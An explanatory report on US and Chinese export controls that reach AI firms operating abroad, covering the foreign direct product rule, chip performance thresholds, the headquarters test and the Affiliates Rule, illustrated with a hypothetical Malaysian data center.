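# Extraterritorial export controls on AI firms operating abroad

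## What does it mean for a state to control AI firms abroad?

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners, or require official permission for it. They become extraterritorial when a state applies them to events outside its borders, such as a resale between two foreign companies or the work one of its citizens does for an employer overseas. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rules that matter most are those of the United States and China. The US rules center on advanced chips, because AI firms in many countries depend on chips that US companies design. The Chinese rules center on technology developed in China and on the firms and staff that take it elsewhere.

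An AI firm can have its headquarters in one country, its servers in another and its engineers in a third. The host state is the country where the data center, subsidiary or staff are located, and it governs them through its courts, police and tax office. The home state is the country where the firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or where its technology originated. If the headquarters and the technology's origin are in different countries, both countries may claim authority over what the firm does.

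### Exports, reexports and licenses

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of this work, writing and enforcing export controls on commercial technology. BIS (2026) says its mission is to advance national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, so it weighs trade interests alongside military ones. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which BIS's *What is a reexport?* describes as goods, software and technologies with both commercial and military or proliferation uses. The State Department controls weapons exports and the Treasury runs financial sanctions and embargoes, and a single deal can need clearance from more than one of these agencies.

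Three kinds of event trigger the EAR. The definitions below come from the April 2026 text of BIS's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR.

An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. If the item passes through another country on the way, it counts as an export to the final destination. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

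A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A Dutch dealer who sends a controlled US machine to Vietnam is reexporting it and may need the US government's permission, even though neither party to the sale is American. Reexports also have a "deemed" form, in which someone abroad releases controlled technology to a national of a third country.

An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. For example, selling a server to another company in that country is an in-country transfer even if the server stays where it is.

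All three definitions describe somebody sending, showing or handing over something. Renting computing power fits them badly, since the customer gets results over a network and never receives the chip. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this position with a new rule in November 2026.

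A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that would otherwise be illegal. Many transactions need none, and BIS warns readers not to confuse "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS claims authority over an item or activity, with "requires a license". Whether a seller needs a license depends on whether and where the item appears on the Commerce Control List (advanced AI chips are under entry 3A090), where it is going, who will use it, and for what. The same chip may need a license for one country but not for another. Even a transaction that would normally need a license may qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission for transactions that meet published conditions.

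BIS's *Part 772* defines a license applicant as the person with authority to determine and control the export or reexport. The applicant is normally a seller or shipper, and the buyer often has no direct dealings with BIS.

BIS also publishes how it intends to judge license applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review". This difference can matter more than the license requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a license but now had a real prospect of getting one.

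### Country Group D:5

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and many AI rules depend on one of them, Country Group D:5, which lists the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* takes the list from the State Department, whose version prevails if the two differ. The group includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules usually add it by name.

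The AI rules thus use a list that another department keeps for another purpose. Public debate about the rules is nearly always about China, but they also cover firms from any other embargoed country.

### Five ways to reach activity abroad

To regulate a transaction abroad, a state needs a handle, which is a fact that connects the transaction to that state or to the danger the state fears. The US and Chinese rules on AI use five handles, often in combination.

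A state can control AI firms abroad by regulating the items they use. The US Export Administration Regulations apply to US-origin goods wherever they are and however often they have changed hands. They also cover foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. China issued a comparable control in October 2025 for products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended it the next month until November 10, 2026. With a few exceptions, the US rules do not cover technology or software that its holder has released to the public with no limits on further distribution.

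Some controls depend on **the end use or end user**. A seller may need a license because of what the buyer will do with the item, even if the destination alone would require none. BIS also applies this rule to in-country transfers. The best-known instrument is the Entity List, a register of named organizations to which most sales of items subject to the EAR require a license. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also regulates by end use and end user. Exporters must supply documents on both, and the commerce ministry can blacklist foreign buyers who break their commitments. These rules depend heavily on what the seller knows or could have found out.

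A state can base its controls on where a firm or its owner is headquartered. Since November 2023 the United States has required a license to supply advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement applies even when the company receiving the chips is located elsewhere. Supplying the chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Ireland therefore requires a license, much as supplying them to its parent in Shenzhen does.

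Ownership is a related but separate test. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies in which listed entities together hold 50 percent or more. BIS then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so it was due back in force after that date unless BIS extended the suspension.

A state can base its controls on a person's nationality. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover specific activities of "US persons" anywhere, even when no US item is involved. These activities are mainly support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles and certain military-intelligence users. A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident wherever they live, anyone in the United States, or an entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. China's Export Control Law likewise covers Chinese citizens and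 organizations that provide controlled items to foreigners. The recipient's nationality can also matter. Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality.

**A state can base its control on where the technology was developed.** China does this more than the United States does in disputes over AI companies. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and a company that developed a listed technology in China needs permission to transfer it abroad. Moving the headquarters does not change where the work took place, which mattered when China undid Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore. The United States similarly claims control over US-origin technology, though it seldom needs to argue from where a whole company started.

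BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), combines the handles. It requires a license when someone supplies a certain class of chip (item), knowing that a data center will use it to sell large amounts of computing power (end use) to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau (headquarters). Each added condition leaves BIS fewer transactions to police, but gives firms another fact to check about their customers, which a customer might conceal.

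### A state's own firms and a rival's firms

A rule that binds a state's own firms overseas differs from one aimed at a rival's firms in a third country, although the same document may contain both.

When the United States tells a US cloud company how to run its data center in Malaysia, it is regulating a company formed under US law, whose directors, bank accounts and shareholders are within reach of US courts. Malaysia may object to particular demands, but it admitted the company knowing it was American. The boundary of this category is not always clear. A US company's foreign branch is a US person under the EAR, but a subsidiary that the company incorporates under Malaysian law generally is not.

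The United States has none of those connections to a Chinese company in Malaysia, so its chip rules mostly bind the company's potential suppliers rather than the company itself. A supplier could be a US chip designer, but it could just as easily be a Taiwanese server maker or a Singapore landlord, from a country that is not part of the dispute. Much of the legal and diplomatic difficulty in this field comes from these third-country firms, which have to refuse business that their own governments may be happy for them to accept.

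The November 2026 rule explicitly treats firms differently by home state. It newly requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting conditions. A US company and a Malaysian company could therefore order identical chips for neighboring sites, and only the Malaysian company's order would need a destination-based license.

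### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can pass laws about conduct abroad more easily than it can enforce them there. International lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules about conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel obedience by searching premises, seizing goods or arresting people. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. It left states wide freedom to legislate about events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.

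The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to conduct investigations abroad, require information from people there, and check on buyers before granting a license and on goods after delivery. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) commits to acting with "due care" in a foreign jurisdiction and following the host state's laws "to the extent possible". That qualifier leaves BIS some discretion, but it gives US officials no right to force their way into a warehouse in Johor. If the host state refuses a visit, BIS is mostly limited to acting from the United States.

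BIS can still hurt a firm abroad by refusing its next license, putting it on the Entity List, or issuing a denial order, which bars a named person or firm, US or foreign, from dealings in items subject to the EAR. Prosecutors can pursue assets and people in the United States. These measures work best on a firm that needs more US chips or does business in dollars, and less well on one that already has all the chips it wants and whose staff have no plans to travel to the United States.

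Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), complying with US rules does not relieve a firm of its duties under foreign law, or vice versa. If the host state orders what the home state forbids, the company has to decide which state it would be less harmful to its business to disobey.

### An example: the data center in Malaysia

A hypothetical data center in Malaysia raises most of these problems at once. It holds advanced AI chips that a US company designed and a factory in Taiwan made. A Singapore company owns the data center. A Chinese AI lab, working from offices in China, rents its computing power to train a model. One of the engineers who maintain the machines is a US citizen.

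The arrangement raises at least these questions:

- The chips went from Taiwan to Malaysia and never entered the United States. Did anyone need a US license to ship them?
- Which headquarters count, those of the Singapore owner or those of the Chinese tenant? Would the answer change if a Chinese group bought half of the owner?
- When the lab logs in from China, has anybody exported anything?
- Suppose the lab signed its lease a year after the chips arrived. Does the owner now need permission for machines it already has?
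- May the American engineer keep the job?
- If the lab's founders move to Singapore and sell the finished model to a US buyer, can China stop the sale?
- Can a US official inspect the racks, or demand the customer records, if Malaysia says no?
- What can the United States do to the Singapore company if it ignores the rules, and what can Singapore or Malaysia do in return?

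## How does US law follow a chip made and sold outside the United States?

The chips in the Malaysian data center went from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can still cover them under either of two rules. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up enough of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), they apply if the maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. A Taiwanese chip may contain no US-made part and still fall under the FDPR, so US control over AI chips abroad depends mostly on that rule.

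Both rules determine only whether the EAR apply. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* notes that whether a license is required is a separate question.

### The de minimis rule

The de minimis calculation divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the finished item. The EAR apply if the result is above 25 percent, or above 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed destinations such as Iran and Cuba. US content counts as "controlled" only if it would need a license to go to the same destination on its own.

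Suppose a German company builds a measuring instrument and sells it to a Chinese customer for $100,000. The instrument contains $20,000 of US sensors that would need a license for China and $30,000 of ordinary US parts that would not. Only the sensors count, so the US share of the price is 20 percent and the sale is outside the EAR. If the sensors cost $30,000, the share would be 30 percent and the sale would be subject to the EAR. The German company could then avoid the EAR by buying some of its sensors in Japan.

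For some items, any amount of US content is enough to bring them under US control. The November 2026 rule on remote access works this way. According to Morrison Foerster, a reseller who knows that chips are destined for a prohibited data center use cannot rely on the de minimis rule, and US-origin chips stay controlled even after someone builds them into a foreign-made server.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

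*Out of Control*, Teter's 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, divides the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) into three parts: the foreign-made product (the output), the US technology behind it (the input), and the place or person that will receive it. Teter counts nine versions of the rule, each with its own list of inputs, limits on outputs, and destinations or users. The rule covers an item only if the item meets all the conditions of at least one version.

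A product can meet the input condition in two ways. One is to be a "direct product" of listed US technology or software, which BIS defines as the immediate product of using that technology or software. An example is a chip that a factory makes from a US company's design files. Listed technology and software have entry numbers on the Commerce Control List, such as 3E001. The first digit shows the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter shows whether the entry covers software (D) or technology (E).

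The alternative is the plant test. A product meets this test if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of listed technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and production includes every stage from engineering to quality assurance. In most versions of the test, the equipment can come from outside the United States, so a machine built in Japan with listed US technology counts.

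Companies have misjudged how much of their manufacturing process they need to check for US technology. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over drives it had sold to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Seagate had checked only the last stage of its process, and BIS's position was that the whole process counts.

An example shows how the input, output and destination conditions combine. A Korean factory makes a simple $5 image sensor for phones from its own design, with no US parts. One of the factory's essential machines came from California and is a direct product of listed US technology.

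- The US content is zero, so the de minimis rule does not apply.
- If the factory sells the sensor to an ordinary Chinese phone maker, the FDPR does not apply either. The machine satisfies the input condition, but the sensor is not a controlled type of product and the buyer is not on a list.
- If the factory sells the same sensor to Huawei, the sale is subject to the EAR, because the version of the rule written for Huawei has no limit on the type of product.
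- If the factory makes an advanced AI chip on the same line, the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

The Korean company could avoid the de minimis rule by changing its parts supplier, but to avoid the FDPR it would have to replace the machine and any other essential equipment with a similar history.

### From military goods to Huawei

The US government introduced the rule in 1959 to stop foreign factories from using US technology to make strategic goods for the Soviet bloc. Until 2019, according to Teter, it covered military items and satellites without much controversy. The rule applied only if the product was sensitive, the technology was controlled, and the goods were going to particular countries. The old "national security" version still has all three conditions.

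The first Trump administration used the rule to target a single company, Huawei. In May 2020 BIS extended it to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with US tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS removed the requirement that Huawei design the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

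The August 2020 version of the rule applies to nearly any product with a qualifying US input if the seller knows that Huawei, or another company with the same mark on the Entity List, is involved. The company counts as involved if it is the buyer or an intermediary in the deal, or if the product will go into something it makes or orders. The rule therefore also covers a supplier's suppliers.

Teter mainly criticizes BIS for removing the limit on outputs, which extended the rule to goods with no evident military use. In her example, which shows the rule at its broadest, a European carmaker cannot ship a sedan to one of the listed companies. The rule would apply only if the car had a qualifying US input, and BIS can license the sale. Still, the example shows how much BIS changed the rule in 2020, and Teter doubts that the resulting rule is lawful.

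BIS soon reused the design of its Huawei rule. In February 2022 it gathered the scattered versions of the foreign direct product rule into one section of the regulations, 734.9 (BIS 2022). Later that month, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced two more versions for Russia and Belarus (Export Compliance Training Institute, *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*). BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls, so companies there needed permission only from their own governments.

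In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to AI with three versions for China. The first covers advanced chips, and the second covers items for Chinese supercomputers. The third extends the Huawei approach to companies that BIS marks with "footnote 4" on the Entity List, mostly for their work on advanced computing. According to a BIS table, the output covered by this third version can be any item. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that a year later BIS gave the mark to 13 more Chinese chip design companies and affiliates, and that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, needed a license to send them chips from then on.

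The next expansion, in December 2024, concerned chipmaking equipment. BIS created two more versions of the FDPR and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One version covers certain advanced equipment bound for China or another D:5 country. The other covers a broader range of equipment for particular Chinese factories. A machine can fall under the rules merely because it contains a chip made with US technology, as almost every modern machine does.

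BIS exempted equipment shipped from about thirty allied countries from the new license requirements. Japan and the Netherlands, home of the most important toolmakers outside the United States, were among them and had their own controls on chipmaking equipment. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. A Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands was therefore subject mainly to Dutch controls, while a Korean company shipping a similar machine from Korea needed a US license.

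### Section 734.9(h), the version for AI chips

The version of the rule that matters most for AI is paragraph (h) of section 734.9, which BIS calls the advanced computing FDPR.

The input may be software or technology from a list of about twenty entries covering electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. As in the other versions, the product can be made directly from the listed technology or in a plant with qualifying equipment. The list includes fairly ordinary technology as well as the most advanced, so practically any modern chip factory meets the condition.

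The output limit is much narrower. Paragraph (h) covers chips in entry 3A090, computers in entry 4A090 that contain them, and the technology to develop or produce either. It also covers chips and computers that BIS lists under other entries but that perform equally well, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by putting an AI chip into a product with another classification.

BIS has changed the destination condition most. Originally, it was met only if the seller knew that the product was going to China (BIS soon added Macau) or into a controlled product on its way there. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who deliberately avoids asking can still meet the condition. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) widened the condition to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some close partners. This added Saudi Arabia and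 the United Arab Emirates, among others.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a plan to license AI chips worldwide, and BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* rewrote paragraph (h) to match it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. For the next eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the plan were still valid. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the plan, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide destination scope of paragraph (h) and a license exception for advanced computing manufacturing.

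Under the October 2023 wording, an AI chip that went from Taiwan to a Malaysian company was generally outside the EAR, because Malaysia is not in any of the three country groups. BIS would have had to extend the FDPR to Malaysia before requiring a license for it. Under the worldwide scope, the chip is always subject to the EAR, and BIS can add a license requirement for any country by amending a list. It did so in November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries, and the rule allows the Commerce Secretary to designate more after consulting other officials.

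Paragraph (h) has also covered some Chinese technology exported from China. The 2022 version applied to technology that a company headquartered in China or Macau developed for making a chip or a mask, the stencil that factories use to print circuits. Suppose a Shenzhen company designs an AI chip with US design software and sends the files to a foundry in Taiwan. The files are then subject to US law even though a Chinese company created them in China, so BIS can act before the foundry makes anything.

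A company in the middle of a supply chain often cannot tell which tools its suppliers used. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR. Signing is voluntary, and BIS warns that a certificate does not replace a company's own checks. Some companies told BIS in 2023 that the rules were still too hard to follow. One estimated that the new controls affected tens of millions of components and other items, and another feared that small firms would refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the chip definition and added five warning signs for exporters.

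### The chip in the Malaysian data center

For the hypothetical data center, the test runs as follows.

1. **Input.** A US company designed the chip in California and sent the design files to Taiwan. The files are listed US technology, so the chip is their direct product. The Taiwanese factory also uses essential US equipment, which would be enough without the files.
2. **Output.** The chip is powerful enough for entry 3A090.
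3. **Destination.** Paragraph (h) applies worldwide, so Malaysia qualifies.
4. **License.** The chip is subject to the EAR, and shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport. Whether the shipper needs a license depends on the date and the customer.

The shipper in this example has needed a license since November 19, 2026, because the owner is a Singapore company with no US parent and so does not qualify for the exemption for US-headquartered firms. If the chips had arrived in the summer of 2026, sending them to Malaysia would not by itself have required a license, though a Chinese parent or a prohibited use could have.

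Assembly in another country makes little difference. If a Taiwanese company ships the chips to Mexico and a contractor there builds them into servers, the servers fall under entry 4A090 or a related entry, and the same analysis applies. Having a Taiwanese company design the chip would also change little, because the factory's equipment would still satisfy the plant test even though the design might no longer be US technology.

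### Total processing performance

Whether a chip belongs in entry 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). AI models consist largely of multiplications whose results the chip adds together, and TPP measures how fast a chip can do this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this advantage. If the formula gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest result counts.

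Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has an advertised speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. BIS ignores the shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. The calculation is:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast and the result is the same.

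A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest part of entry 3A090, whatever its maker designed it for. The H200 has more than three times that TPP. Data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also qualify if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a company could buy many small, efficient chips and combine them. A further category covers somewhat weaker data center chips.

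TPP also affects how BIS treats an application. Pillsbury explains that under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so it does not qualify for case-by-case review. BIS now also measures whole data centers by adding up the TPP of the chips they rent out.

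Numerical limits give companies a reason to design chips just below them. The October 2022 version of entry 3A090 also required fast communication between chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but calculated as fast as the originals. BIS removed the communication condition a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below a lower threshold of 2,400. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20 anyway, citing its memory and communication speeds. All of these chips still involved US technology, but Nvidia had changed their performance so that the strictest controls would not apply.

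Foundries find the formula harder to apply because they know a chip's layout but not always its performance or its real buyer. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for a different Chinese customer. BIS responded in January 2025 with a presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, which foundries and packaging companies must follow unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption: using an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or an authorized designer that meets set criteria. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers from certain countries.

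### What the rule depends on

The FDPR works only as long as foreign manufacturers need US technology or software. The rule would not apply to a chip, however powerful, that was designed with non-US software and made in a plant with no essential equipment derived from listed US technology. Nagpal's *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* ties the rule's effectiveness to the dominance of US technology in the supply chain.

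US dominance in chipmaking tools and software is still considerable. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Three suppliers with large US operations, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate chip design software. Even ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines, gets a key light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. China relied on the same kind of dependence in 2025 when it imposed controls on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

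The United States can claim legal authority over a chip even after losing practical leverage over its production. Huawei's AI chips come partly from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, which installed US machines before the controls tightened. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips in breach of US export controls, and that companies using them risked penalties. On BIS's view, US law covers a chip that one Chinese company designed and another made in China. BIS cannot take back the machines. It can withhold new equipment, spare parts and service, but these matter less as Chinese suppliers improve.

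The clearest evidence that companies are removing US technology comes from China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. US controls are only part of the reason. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. But because of the controls, a Chinese chipmaker that once bought the best machine available now has to consider whether its supplier will be allowed to repair it.

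Outside China, the evidence of a shift away from US technology is mostly warnings. In the 2023 consultation, a member of Congress passed on a company's concern that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Teter also expects foreign companies to become more hesitant to rely on US technology. However, companies that lose sales have an interest in predicting this. A chipmaker outside China that avoided US tools would also have to replace them throughout its factory and might make worse chips.

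The satellite industry offers a precedent. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites to its stricter arms export rules, under which even a small US part could require a license. A European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled US parts, and several flew on Chinese rockets. The United States returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014, partly because US manufacturers had lost business. Chipmakers would probably take much longer to move away from US technology, because they would have to change their factories rather than just replace components.

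BIS's December 2024 equipment rules are partly meant to slow this down. They restrict the machines that China needs to build advanced factories, which makes it harder for China to produce AI chips without US technology. The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands serve the same purpose, because a Dutch toolmaker that can export under Dutch rules has less reason to remove US parts from its machines. However, the United States then depends on the Dutch government to refuse the sales that Washington would have refused.

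## When does a company's headquarters decide which chips it may buy abroad?

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended on where a chip was going. A Chinese company needed a license to buy the best chips for a data center in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore generally did not. BIS closed this gap with the headquarters test, which took effect on November 17, 2023 and applies to any company with a parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company operates.

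The test applies whatever the company's business, so a Chinese game studio's subsidiary needs a licensed supplier just as a defense contractor's does. It also covers companies that few people think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars has its head office in Gothenburg, but the Geely group of Hangzhou owns most of it. As the rule is worded, anyone selling advanced AI chips to Volvo in Sweden needs a US license.

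Headquarters also affected how BIS judged an application. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* reports that, under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of approval to sales to some controlled destinations outside Group D:5, such as Saudi Arabia. If the Saudi buyer had a Chinese parent, BIS applied a presumption of denial.

Sellers of some less powerful chips could seek a license exception. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) describe the process: the seller notified BIS and waited up to 25 days for it to either confirm the exception or tell the seller to apply for a license. Sellers had to give this notice for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere in the world.

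### Why the test was in doubt for a year

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the headquarters test almost redundant for the strongest chips, because exporting them nearly everywhere would require a license. BIS therefore moved the headquarters-based license requirement for those chips from its section on end users into the new worldwide requirement. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the headquarters test for those chips had lapsed too.

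Only the license requirement for the most advanced chips was in doubt. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS had left the requirement for weaker chips in its original place. A company could therefore argue that its Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy weaker chips but not the most advanced ones, a result BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

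On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance saying that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

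*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain, and that trade lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise wrote that BIS had closed an ambiguity.

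The record supports the lawyers' view that the policy was not new. BIS had already said in a January 2026 rule on sales to China that it was keeping its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. Covington (2026), another law firm, told clients that month that the administration was still enforcing the test. But China objected to the policy itself, whether or not it was new.

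BIS also seems to have assumed that some companies had misread its position. The guidance allows "bona fide" data center operators to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips until further notice. Without this relief, an operator could break US law by using or repairing chips it knew were supplied illegally. BIS did not define "bona fide", and Baker McKenzie advised operators to review their obligations whenever they take on clients or add capacity.

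Shortly before the guidance came out, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress needed for its earlier promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule to take effect. Exporters still carried on as before. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of the remaining doubt by describing the headquarters requirement as current law.

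### Building in China or abroad

In January 2026, between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China. It began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case, but only when they went from the United States to users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, and for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

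A seller who wants case-by-case review must have an independent US laboratory test a sample of each shipment. The chips mostly come from Taiwan, so the seller has to bring them to the United States first. According to Covington, the chips would presumably also incur the 25 percent tariff that President Trump imposed on certain advanced chips the same week, which would be $7,500 on a chip valued at $30,000. Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would receive 25 percent from such sales.

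The seller must also show that exports will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity that US customers need. It may not ship more units of a product to China and Macau than half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. The seller must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own remote customers and must list any from Russia, Iran and six other places.

The January policy produced the following results for a Chinese AI company planning a data center:

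| Location and chips | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| China, H200s shipped from the United States | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| China, H200s shipped directly from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
| Ireland, H200s for the company's own subsidiary | Presumption of denial |
| China or Ireland, Nvidia's more powerful B200s | Presumption of denial |

The company thus had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Dublin. This is odd if the aim is to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, since an Irish site would be easier for US officials to visit. BIS did not explain the difference in its introduction to the rule. A likely reason is that testing and the tariff both depend on the chips passing through the United States, though BIS could have required the same route for chips going to Ireland.

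A US license might not be enough to build in China. In January 2026, according to Covington, the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases such as academic research. The Chinese government could therefore block a Chinese company's purchase even if the US government would consider allowing it.

Chinese companies have responded by using data centers in Southeast Asia, which Liu describes as a way to get computing power for their next models. To own chips there, a company needs a supplier with a US license. Renting them from a local operator was an easier way to avoid the headquarters test, at least until the November 2026 rule.

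### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

BIS has a separate way of taking a subsidiary's ownership into account, based on its blacklists. Placing a company on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary under another name, and sellers had to decide whether they were really dealing with the parent.

BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covered companies owned 50 percent or more by parties on the Entity List, on a second list of military end users, or under certain Treasury sanctions. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modeled the rule on the Treasury's long-standing rule for financial sanctions.

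Stakes held by different listed companies are added together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a Malaysian firm and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the restrictions apply. Indirect stakes also count under the Treasury's method. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a data center operator, the operator is covered because each link in the chain reaches 50 percent, even though the listed company's economic share is only a quarter.

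The rule would make little difference when a Chinese group's wholly owned subsidiary wants advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already applies. It would matter more for other data center purchases. For example, a listed group's subsidiary in Singapore would need a licensed supplier even for ordinary US network equipment. The rule would also cover companies headquartered outside D:5 countries if listed shareholders together owned half of them.

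BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, after Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea. China also suspended its rare earth controls as a result of those talks, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* (2025). The US suspension applied to affiliates in all countries, including those with no Chinese connection.

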